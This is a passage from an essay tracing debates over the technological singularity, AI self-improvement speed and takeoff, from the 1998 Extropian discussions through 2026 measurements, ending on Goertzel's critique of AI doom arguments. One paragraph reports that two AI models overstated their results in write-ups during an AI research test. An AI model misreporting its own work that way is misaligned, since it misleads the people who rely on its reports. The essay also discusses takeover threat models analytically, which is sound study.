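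Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, went furthest, arguing that a person can in principle work through any computation, so with enough time and data an open-minded human could understand anything a superior mind did. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this "flat wrong". He wrote that some processes might need a quintillion (10¹⁸) distinct states, and put the number of connections in a brain at 10¹⁴. A person with a pencil could carry out every step of such a process and never grasp what it was doing as a whole. This is a good answer to Sullivan, but it does little to support Vinge's idea, because predicting what a mind will do can be far easier than following its thoughts. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he wrote that he might bet on the visible behaviour of superintelligences obeying a few simple rules.

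Anders Sandberg had sorted singularities differently, into three versions that the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on. In the "Transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is when progress is fastest and begins to slow down, as it does halfway up an S-shaped curve. The "Wall", or prediction horizon, is a date after which the world gets too strange for people to predict or understand much of it. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas because it is so overwhelming. Discussions of it tended to end with someone saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, which closes off inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does for believers. Two years later he made the point again, telling the list that people who stop trying to predict are "giving up their own rationality".

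Hanson quoted Sandberg's remark and complained that many of Vinge's fans "regularly rebuke others for considering such analysis". He asked Vinge to rebuke them in turn. Vinge did not rebuke anyone, but replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself and that, if the transition was slow, doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

Hanson's complaint deserves some weight, because a rebuke for asking a question is one of the better signs of an orthodoxy. He knew the list well, and Bostrom also thought that unpredictability created a "mental block". But Hanson gave no names or examples, and he was running the community's main debate on the subject when he complained, so whatever rebukes he had received had not kept him from being heard.

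### How fast would machines improve?

Max More, the founder of the Extropian movement, had "no doubt" that human-level AI would arrive at some point. But he questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within weeks at most. Most people to whom Vinge had explained the idea instead doubted human-level AI but found the step from there to superintelligence easy to accept.

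More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued against a quick leap to superintelligence by pointing out that people already provide plenty of human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not used theirs to make people smarter. He also argued that change would not be sudden, because a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much effect on productivity.

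Hanson wrote that some people imagine an engineer who works on making itself 1% smarter, and assume that the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. On those assumptions, its intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. But if the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, the later ones get harder.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each redesign makes a machine 1% smarter, that the first redesign takes a year, and that a machine 1% smarter does the same work 1% faster. If every redesign requires the same amount of work, the times in years are 1, 1/1.01, 1/1.01² and so on, and the whole endless series adds up to

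1 / (1 − 1/1.01) = 101 years.

Infinitely many redesigns fit into 101 years. If each redesign also takes 1% more work than the one before, the extra work exactly cancels the extra ability, so every redesign takes a year and the machine improves by a steady 1% a year. If each redesign takes 2% more work, each one takes longer than the last, and the machine's growth is roughly linear, with each year adding about 1% of its starting intelligence.

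| Work needed for each redesign | Years until twice as smart | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 51 | 76 | 88 |
| Rises 1% each time | 70 | 139 | 209 |
| Rises 2% each time | 100 | 298 | 691 |

The explosion can happen even if each redesign takes more work than the last. If the work rises by half a percent each time, infinitely many redesigns still fit into 202 years. To rule out an explosion, Hanson therefore needed to show that improvements get harder at least as fast as the designer gets better.

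His evidence was meant to suggest that further improvements get harder to make. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefits of further schooling eventually shrink. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady rate for a century. Computers had made engineers far more capable, yet chips kept improving at about the same pace because the design problems had grown harder too. The chip example is the most relevant, since engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, and growth there looks steady. But in all these examples, human brains do much of the work, and nobody is redesigning them, so the examples are weak evidence about a machine that does all the work itself.

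Yudkowsky had published an example of the kind Hanson was criticising. In it, researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. If computers as capable as people did the research, their first doubling would take two years, the next one year because they now thought twice as fast, and the third six months. All the doublings together, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, would take four years. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without computer hardware doubling three times as fast, so the pace of research was clearly not proportional to the thinking available. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to illustrate positive feedback, and that the scenario was not plausible as it stood.

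Yudkowsky made his serious case in *Singularity Analysis*, which began as a response to the other comments. He called More's doubt about the leap to superintelligence the best objection raised. He argued that a more intelligent AI can make its own code more efficient, which frees computing power that makes the AI more intelligent still. If the gains shrink each round, the AI gets stuck at what he called a bottleneck. If each gain produces another at least as large, the AI has passed the "Transcend Point" and keeps improving. Yudkowsky expected the worst bottleneck to come below human level, while the AI did not yet understand how programs are designed. He thought an AI that got through it would quickly surpass humans.

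While making this argument, Yudkowsky repeatedly acknowledged that More could be right. He noted that humans all have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that any mind faces a barrier at that level. He replied that genes, not human intelligence, wire human brains, so a barrier that stopped evolution might not stop a programmer. This is a fair point against More's comparison with cognitive scientists, who cannot rewrite their own neurons. But Yudkowsky had no measurements of how much intelligence an AI gains from more efficient code, and he subtitled the page "A Series of Educated Guesses".

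On the list, Yudkowsky sounded much surer. He said he thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and the resources of a Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Hanson observed that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler were "Strong Singularitarians" too. Hanson asked whether they all meant the same thing by that, and why, if so many experts agreed, he could not find a single coherent analysis that had been through editorial review. He also asked what "a billion times human power" meant, since machines were already far faster than people at arithmetic, and proposed measuring a mind by the income it could earn from solving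 real problems. They resumed the argument at much greater length in 2008.

### Passing trends and old hopes

Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist, challenged the idea by looking at the history of forecasting. In the early 1970s his father had drawn him a graph of growing complexity, from galaxies to modern technology, that ended in 2030, and it excited him for years. By 1998 he had noticed that forecasters had extrapolated population growth until it slowed, then energy use until that slowed, then expansion into space, and were now extrapolating computer memory and speed. He thought that people in every period pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is growing fastest, and then see all of history as leading up to it. As an example of such extrapolation, he recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five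 years.

Vinge agreed about the pattern but thought computing was a special case, because there was a plausible link between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence. This was the right kind of reply, because Chislenko had given a good reason to distrust a curve with no mechanism behind it, and Vinge offered a mechanism. Chislenko also expected people might soon lose interest in computing power and track something else, but forecasters still track it nearly three decades later.

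Chislenko added that extra computing power alone would not be enough. If people could model a small insect's intelligence and then got a computer a million times faster, they would have "a lot of very fast insects", and somebody would still have to find better designs.

The science-fiction writer David Brin placed the singularity in a tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher existence through knowledge and skill. His earlier examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Such hopes often came with contempt for existing society and a belief in salvation outside it, a point later writers developed into a full comparison with religion. Brin still thought a singularity highly likely. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and he saw only three possible outcomes: a singularity or something like it, self-destruction, or a retreat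 to a more traditional society. He expected a singularity because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to hope for one but poor evidence that it will happen.

Yudkowsky made no concession to such worries in his own comment. He argued that the singularity would happen unless humanity died out first, and that it was good because superintelligent minds would be better than humans at working out what is good. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He abandoned this position within a few years.

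Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment, and said that knowing this should make him very careful in judging its conclusions. He pointed out that many successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true, but added that sometimes both are. His willingness to explain to his critics why his favourite supporter sounded so persuasive suggests that he was not dogmatic.

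### What Vinge was prepared to defend

By the time the open debate began, Vinge had reduced his thesis to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had dropped the image of an opaque wall and any claim about how quickly the world would change after superhuman intelligence appeared. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that some resistance always stops a real process from becoming infinite. Vinge replied that he had never meant that anything would. When Peter McCluskey suggested "transcendence" as a less misleading name, Vinge liked it and admitted that the hint of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity".

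Hanson was mostly satisfied about unknowability, and in his message *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) he turned to what he now saw as the central issue, timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that technology might produce superhuman minds and an unimaginable world given a billion years. Vinge seemed to expect the minds within decades and the unimaginable world a few years after that. Vinge argued for this speed by analogy. Animals adapt through natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. Humans adapt thousands of times faster because they can test ideas in their heads, and computers that run such simulations faster still should bring a similar jump.

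Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors, and objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that progress had hardly accelerated over the past century, even though computers had become vastly faster. Finney suggested that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking power to make a difference, and that their effect would show once they supplied more than human brains did. Hanson thought that even then the economy might only double every two years, which would be astonishing but perhaps not fast enough for Vinge's idea.

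Vinge did not take up the challenge. He had warned Hanson that teaching might make his replies slow or brief. On 16 September he sent the list the same two points and ranked the outcomes he would bet on. He put a very fast takeoff through a large network of small systems first, and no singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up within the hour, writing "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about timing were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them.

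Hanson's criticism was a little unfair to Vinge, who had labelled his opinions about speed as conjectures and said which developments would count against him. But Hanson had found a real problem. The two-point thesis is easy to defend, but it hadn't made the 1993 paper famous. A believer can retreat to it under questioning and return to the dramatic version afterwards without having to give anything up. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was asking the wrong question. He saw the singularity as a real event that happens to civilisations and that Vinge had noticed, so what Vinge thought about it didn't matter. Hanson had chosen to focus on one man's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people".

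### The doubt that nobody raised

The commenters challenged the speed of the transition, the idea of a wall that blocks prediction, the name "singularity", the motives of believers and the assumption that a superintelligence would want to dominate anyone. On the last point, Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, observed that humans don't dominate bacteria in any sense that would matter to the bacteria. None of the commenters argued that machines could never match human minds. Vinge made that case himself because it was the most common objection he met elsewhere and, he wrote, it "hasn't had much play in these commentaries".

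Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously been impossible. The explanation might be what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only steady progress, much as Kurzweil later told Kelly. If programmers went on building large systems by conventional engineering, Vinge would bet on failure. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way. Developers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so by this test the evidence so far favours Vinge's idea.

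Human-level machine intelligence was the nearest thing to an orthodoxy in the discussion, since everyone who addressed it accepted it and hardly anyone defended it. No member denied it, so it is impossible to tell whether doing so would have had consequences. The lack of dissent may also reflect who replied, as 21 of the 34 people invited sent no comment. The movement was open to disagreement on everything else. Its co-founder rejected the fast version of its most exciting idea, and the criticism appeared in its online magazine in 2000 and again in the 2013 anthology. The anthology included eight of the thirteen comments but left out Yudkowsky's, which was the most enthusiastic.

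Members discussed the idea openly but did not reach agreement. Near the end of the two weeks, Yudkowsky posted a parody of the King James Bible in which the Singularity reveals itself to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and others, who each see it in terms of their own profession. The parody ends, "And they are still debating". Hanson's request for a proper analysis also went largely unanswered. In the 2013 anthology, Sandberg reviewed the mathematical models of the singularity and still found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

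Hanson later came close to predicting a singularity himself. On 27 September he reminded the list that he had never said the singularity would not happen, only that its supporters had neither made clear what it was nor argued for it coherently. He had already drafted a paper during the debate that treated economic history as a series of growth modes. By its estimates, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 under farming and every 6.3 under industry, and another jump might be due. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the list that the revised paper "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. Finney (2004) wondered how this fitted with another of Hanson's papers from 1998, which had concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth. By 2008, in a passage that Econlib (2008)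 quoted, Hanson was suggesting that after a jump like the last two the economy might double in between a week and a month. Economists have since taken up the question. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed nine objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster, including production bottlenecks of the kind More had described.

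## Why do members disagree about how fast AI would improve itself?

The 1998 discussion ended without agreement on timing, and members have argued about it ever since. Some of the confusion comes from people using "singularity" for different expectations, as Bostrom pointed out in 1998. In September 2007 Yudkowsky tried to separate these expectations in an essay for the blog of MIRI (2007), then called the Singularity Institute. He described three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

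| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own lifetimes expect too little change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as smart could predict what they will do |
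| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one other, and intelligence shoots up until it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending today's rate of improvement in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI. That person would be predicting what the second school calls unpredictable. They would also be assuming that progress will keep the pace set by human engineers after machines have replaced them, which the third school denies. Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three ideas into "Singularity paste".

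Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to improve itself rapidly, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more of the same size, and *k* is below 1, a single improvement produces 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, including itself. That is ten when *k* is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the process runs until something else stops it. Two people who agree about nearly everything else can therefore expect very different futures because their estimates of *k* differ slightly. The value of *k* doesn't determine how long each step takes, but Yudkowsky expected the steps to be quick because transistors work far faster than neurons.

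### One project or a whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden rise in an AI's abilities, over weeks or hours, within a single project. Both men expected very fast change eventually, but Hanson thought it would spread across the economy as many organisations learned from one another.

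Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for millions to improve a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He wrote that in all of history no more than three bursts of mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

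Hanson described the nearest thing to a real UberTool. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and for years he led a skilled team on that plan. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson argued that good tools depend on "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have made much difference to Engelbart.

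Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better tools helped the engineers write and share documents, but the engineers still did the designing with brains that nobody could improve. An AI that rewrites its own design improves the part that does the designing. Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are built from nearly the same parts as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build cities, so a fairly small change in design can have enormous effects. Hanson attributed much of this success to culture, which let people accumulate and share discoveries. He also did not see why AIs would gain more from earlier successes than human teams with tools do.

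The most useful exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about what lets one competitor get far ahead of the rest. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors. A lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if competitors copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, but that farming and industry had produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several, including how quickly a competitor can use what it produces in its next round of work. They still disagreed about how these factors would apply to AI.

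Later events have partly contradicted both of them. Hanson expected researchers to copy individual human brains into software before they designed a comparable AI, but Scott Alexander noted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that this technology had fallen behind. Hanson was closer on the structure of the industry. AI companies spend billions on training and learn from one another's methods, and several have stayed close together, which doesn't look much like a small team with a few secret insights.

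Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to being right about generality. One broad approach to training has worked for translation, programming, mathematics and much else, without a separate hand-built store of knowledge for each. He has since written that AI generalised faster and earlier in the 2010s than his arguments to Hanson had suggested. He also came to think that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce a dangerous leap before any AI redesigned itself, so his forecast no longer depends on Good's mechanism.

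### Does each improvement get harder?

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen raised a different objection in a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, which disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines their argument that fast hardware is useless without the right software, which people could get by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought neuroscience was far from making the first two possible and AI research was far from the third. He also expected a "complexity brake", meaning that scientists would find intelligence more complicated the more they learned about it.

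Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes, so the brain's basic design must be simpler than its trillions of connections suggest, with much of the complexity coming from repetition and learning. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a production-planning test problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

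AI Impacts considered the dispute unresolved because Allen had described progress without offering measurements to show whether it would be fast enough. Kurzweil did offer a measurement, of progress on a planning problem, but that was a narrow task that mathematicians already knew how to state exactly. Developers have since taken Allen's third route much further than he expected, by training systems with broad abilities without first working out how the brain produces thought. The programs that define and train such a system are short compared with what it learns, which fits Kurzweil's point about compact designs.

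The philosopher David Thorstad has made a more careful case. Thorstad's target is the claim that self-improving machines will keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He thinks that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have mostly assumed the growth they need to prove. One of the arguments he examines comes from Bostrom, who proposed that

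rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

In Bostrom's equation, optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a machine supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, then intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises as fast as intelligence, the machine improves by the same amount each year. The equation doesn't determine which of these will happen. Thorstad argues that Bostrom gives too little reason to expect recalcitrance to stay low.

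Hanson made a similar argument in 1998, but Thorstad has better data. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a process can move only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that physical resources eventually run out. He also points to fields such as chess, where exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in performance.

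The chip figures are weaker evidence against rapid self-improvement than they seem. Over the same four decades, density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort produced around five doublings of density. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of capable researchers, progress would have sped up without limit, even though ideas were getting harder to find. But more chips do not automatically lead to more good researchers. AI might change that, but nobody knows by how much.

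The chess evidence depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, whatever the starting rating. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad could reply that no one has shown which scale is right for intelligence, and that this uncertainty is a problem for people who predict an intelligence explosion.

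Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* partly answers the problem of bottlenecks. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop is likely to come first and has the shortest delays, whereas increasing chip production requires new factories, which take years to build. If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress might still accelerate once AI is also improving chips. An explosion would then still be possible, but the time needed to build factories would slow it.

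### Would weaker AI change the world first?

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the best-known test for the gradual view. He defined a slow takeoff as the world economy completing a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the usual growth rate of 3% a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest global growth in history. He also thought an intelligence explosion was very likely. The two sides disagree much more about how a singularity would arrive than about whether one is coming.

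Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the best one, and that a slightly worse version of superhuman AI would have almost as large an effect, so weaker systems should transform the economy first. He thought nuclear weapons were the biggest exception in the history of technology. AI Impacts looked for similar exceptions in estimates of world output, meaning periods in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but the industrial revolution was not one. Estimates for the ancient world are very rough, but the recent record supports Christiano's view.

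He considered the gap between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. He replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so their failure at both shows little about what happens when engineers try to make each generation of machines more useful.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay in September 2021 by typing comments as he read it, and the two published the transcript that autumn. He said that people often get 95% of the way to a technology without getting even 10% of the benefit. For example, a nuclear pile that is almost critical produces very little power. He could think of no earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and was now worth 10% as much as Amazon. He also thought that regulation would stop weaker AI from reshaping the economy. A program might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design had not been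 the main delay. He mainly expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

These examples show that a nearly finished technology can be almost useless, but Yudkowsky picked them because they fit his argument. Many technologies, including cars and computers, were worth buying when they were much worse than they are now. Yudkowsky put more weight on the chimpanzee example. Evolution got from apes to engineers with few genetic changes, which he took to mean that some small changes in design bring very broad abilities. He accused Christiano of setting aside the one relevant case and falling back on an intuition that change is smooth. Yudkowsky had tried to work out what such cases imply about the returns to greater intelligence in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and had titled its last main chapter "An Open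 Problem".

### Looking for something to bet on

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find predictions that would show who was right. Yudkowsky suggested that one result might already refute Christiano. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from perhaps a quarter of the experience earlier systems needed. In the transcript of their discussion, Christiano replied that methods in that field had recently improved two- to fourfold in a year, and that few people worked on it. He expected smooth progress where many people were competing for a lot of money.

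This reply is reasonable, but it risks making the theory hard to refute, since any surprising jump could be attributed to a neglected field. Yudkowsky said that whenever he proposed a test, he was told that today's world was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind. Christiano then said that a big commercial application of AI would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in a field without much competition. For example, he would have been very surprised if the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial to making robots work. Yudkowsky admitted that he also had trouble finding tests, because he thinks the future is mostly unpredictable.

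Yudkowsky and Christiano each acknowledged some evidence for the other's view. Yudkowsky opened their published exchange with what he considered a small piece of evidence for Christiano's. Christiano agreed that human evolution, in which one species came to dominate nearly everything, looked more like Yudkowsky's account of AI than his own. But he found the comparison unpersuasive because companies, unlike species, can copy their rivals, pool money and hire thousands of people.

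Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement with a deadline. They differed on how likely an AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. If an AI succeeded, that would be one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, because he gave success twice the probability. If none did, that would be about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour, because he gave failure 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%.

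Christiano also wrote that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He added that the change would be smaller if the AI won without solving the hardest problems.

In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won. The victory was modest, because Yudkowsky had also considered the result unlikely, and one commenter had guessed in advance that most people in deep learning would give it more than a 16% chance. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones that AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. Christiano had said he would change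 his mind less in a case very close to this one. He had always thought the contest a poor test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem-proving.

### A forecast under criticism

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, it also published a model of when AI would match the best human programmers at AI companies. Part of the model extended METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete. In one version each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, all the later ones fit within

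5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50 months,

after which the horizon is infinite.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, objected that a curve like this largely determines the answer in advance. On the figures above, a system that begins with one-hour tasks reaches tasks of a working year, about 2,000 hours, in 34 months. A system that begins with one-second tasks, which are 3,600 times shorter, takes only eleven months longer. titotal also argued that past data gave little support for the curve, that the model's assumptions about AI speeding up research fitted the past badly, and that the model did not match a graph its authors had circulated.

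Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledged and corrected some of the errors but defended the steepening curve. He argued that an AI that can do everything a person can do, however long it takes, has no finite horizon, so the curve must steepen at some point if such an AI ever arrives. He also thought that going from one-year to two-year tasks might need fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The first argument is sound, but it shows only that the curve steepens eventually, not that the steepening had begun by 2025, which was what titotal disputed.

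In December 2025 the group replaced the model. Their new forecast for the full automation of programming was about three years later than the old one, mainly because they now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Titotal had criticised the earlier assumption, although the forecasters had their own reasons for revising it. After a detailed objection from outside their circle, they published corrections and then a substantially later forecast, which suggests that they did not treat their timeline as dogma. They still expected AI to automate its own development and then improve very quickly.

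### The evidence from 2026

The first measurements since then supported those who expected fast progress. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

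The doubling time should shrink early in an intelligence explosion, whereas it stays constant in ordinary exponential growth. The new figure therefore makes the steepening curve in *AI 2027* look more plausible than it did when titotal criticized it. But it doesn't show that AI's contribution to research caused the change. Companies also spent far more on training, which could shorten the doubling time for a while without any feedback loop. Doubling the length of task that a model can finish also doesn't double the speed of research.

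Epoch AI tested a harder part of that research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still did not fully solve the task.

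The test favours Hanson's view that research depends on more than raw ability at separate tasks. Models that can finish a day's programming still did badly when they had to find a new idea. But the test covered only one problem, and the comparison was demanding because Epoch AI chose the human method after it had succeeded, in a field where thousands of people try ideas that mostly fail. The exaggerated write-ups may matter more for self-improvement, because a system that misjudges its own experiments will base its next round of work on mistakes.

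People who know this evidence well still read it differently, but a gradualist in this community can think it quite possible that the fast side will soon be proved right. Ege Erdil, who had earlier weighed the objections to explosive economic growth, was on the cautious side in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026. He gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

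So far, Christiano and Hanson have more accurately predicted how progress happens. Abilities have mostly improved along trends that outsiders can measure, several companies have kept pace with one another, and weaker systems became commercial products long before anyone had a superhuman one. Yudkowsky has more accurately predicted how broad a single system's abilities could become, and he was less surprised by the mathematics result. World output has stayed near its usual trend, as he predicted, but this doesn't favor either view, because Christiano also expected AI to have little effect on total output until fairly close to explosive growth.

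The central question, whether progress speeds up or stalls when machines do nearly all the work, is untested because people still choose the research directions, run the companies and build the factories. The two sides also differ in how far events could correct them. Christiano named results that would count against him and lost a bet on one of them. Yudkowsky named outcomes that would fit Christiano's view better than his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before any catastrophe. That doubling would let people see that Christiano was right, whereas the decisive evidence for Yudkowsky's view would arrive at about the same time as the catastrophe.

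## Is the expectation of catastrophe an orthodoxy?

Outsiders now associate this community mainly with the belief that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, but that belief began as dissent within it. Its best-known advocate, Yudkowsky, had earlier argued for building superintelligence as quickly as possible, and he has had to defend his new view against other members ever since.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

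In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that history would reach a point where extrapolation fails. He agreed at once, and his next thought was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life". In *Sites*, a November 1996 message to the Extropians' list, he described a web page he had written on the subject. It offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

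Besides his fear of a war fought with nanotechnology, he had a moral argument for building a superintelligence quickly. He argued that if moral value exists, a superintelligence will probably discover what it is. If it doesn't exist, then a world in which an AI has killed everyone is no worse than the present one, so nobody loses anything by building the AI in either case.

The argument has two gaps. A superintelligence could work out what is good and have no inclination to do it. Value might also be real but depend on what people are like, in which case their extinction would be a loss even if no moral facts existed independently of them. Yudkowsky came to accept both points. He now holds that an AI of any level of intelligence can pursue almost any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis.

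Yudkowsky's writings place the change between 2000 and 2002. In 2000 he was still arguing for speed. A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he treated benevolence as something designers would have to build into a machine, and asked whether a new mind would be "safe or uncaring". By his own account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he did not face what this implied about his earlier designs until late 2002, when he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realised what it would have done. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and called 2002 and 2003 a borderline case.

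Yudkowsky founded an institute to build the technology he later came to fear, and he gave up a view he had defended in public for years. People don't usually acquire a dogma this way. But he has sounded very sure of himself both before and after, so his change of mind is little evidence of whether his argument is good.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The new view was still unusual in 2010, even among people close to the institute. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, was still one of its advisers. He had been its director of research while it helped fund his open-source project, OpenCog. When he blogged about his work, many commenters told him he might kill everyone. One wrote that going ahead without complete certainty that the AI was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

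Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to the view behind these comments. He was discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He said that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together himself from four premises:

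1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little respect for them.
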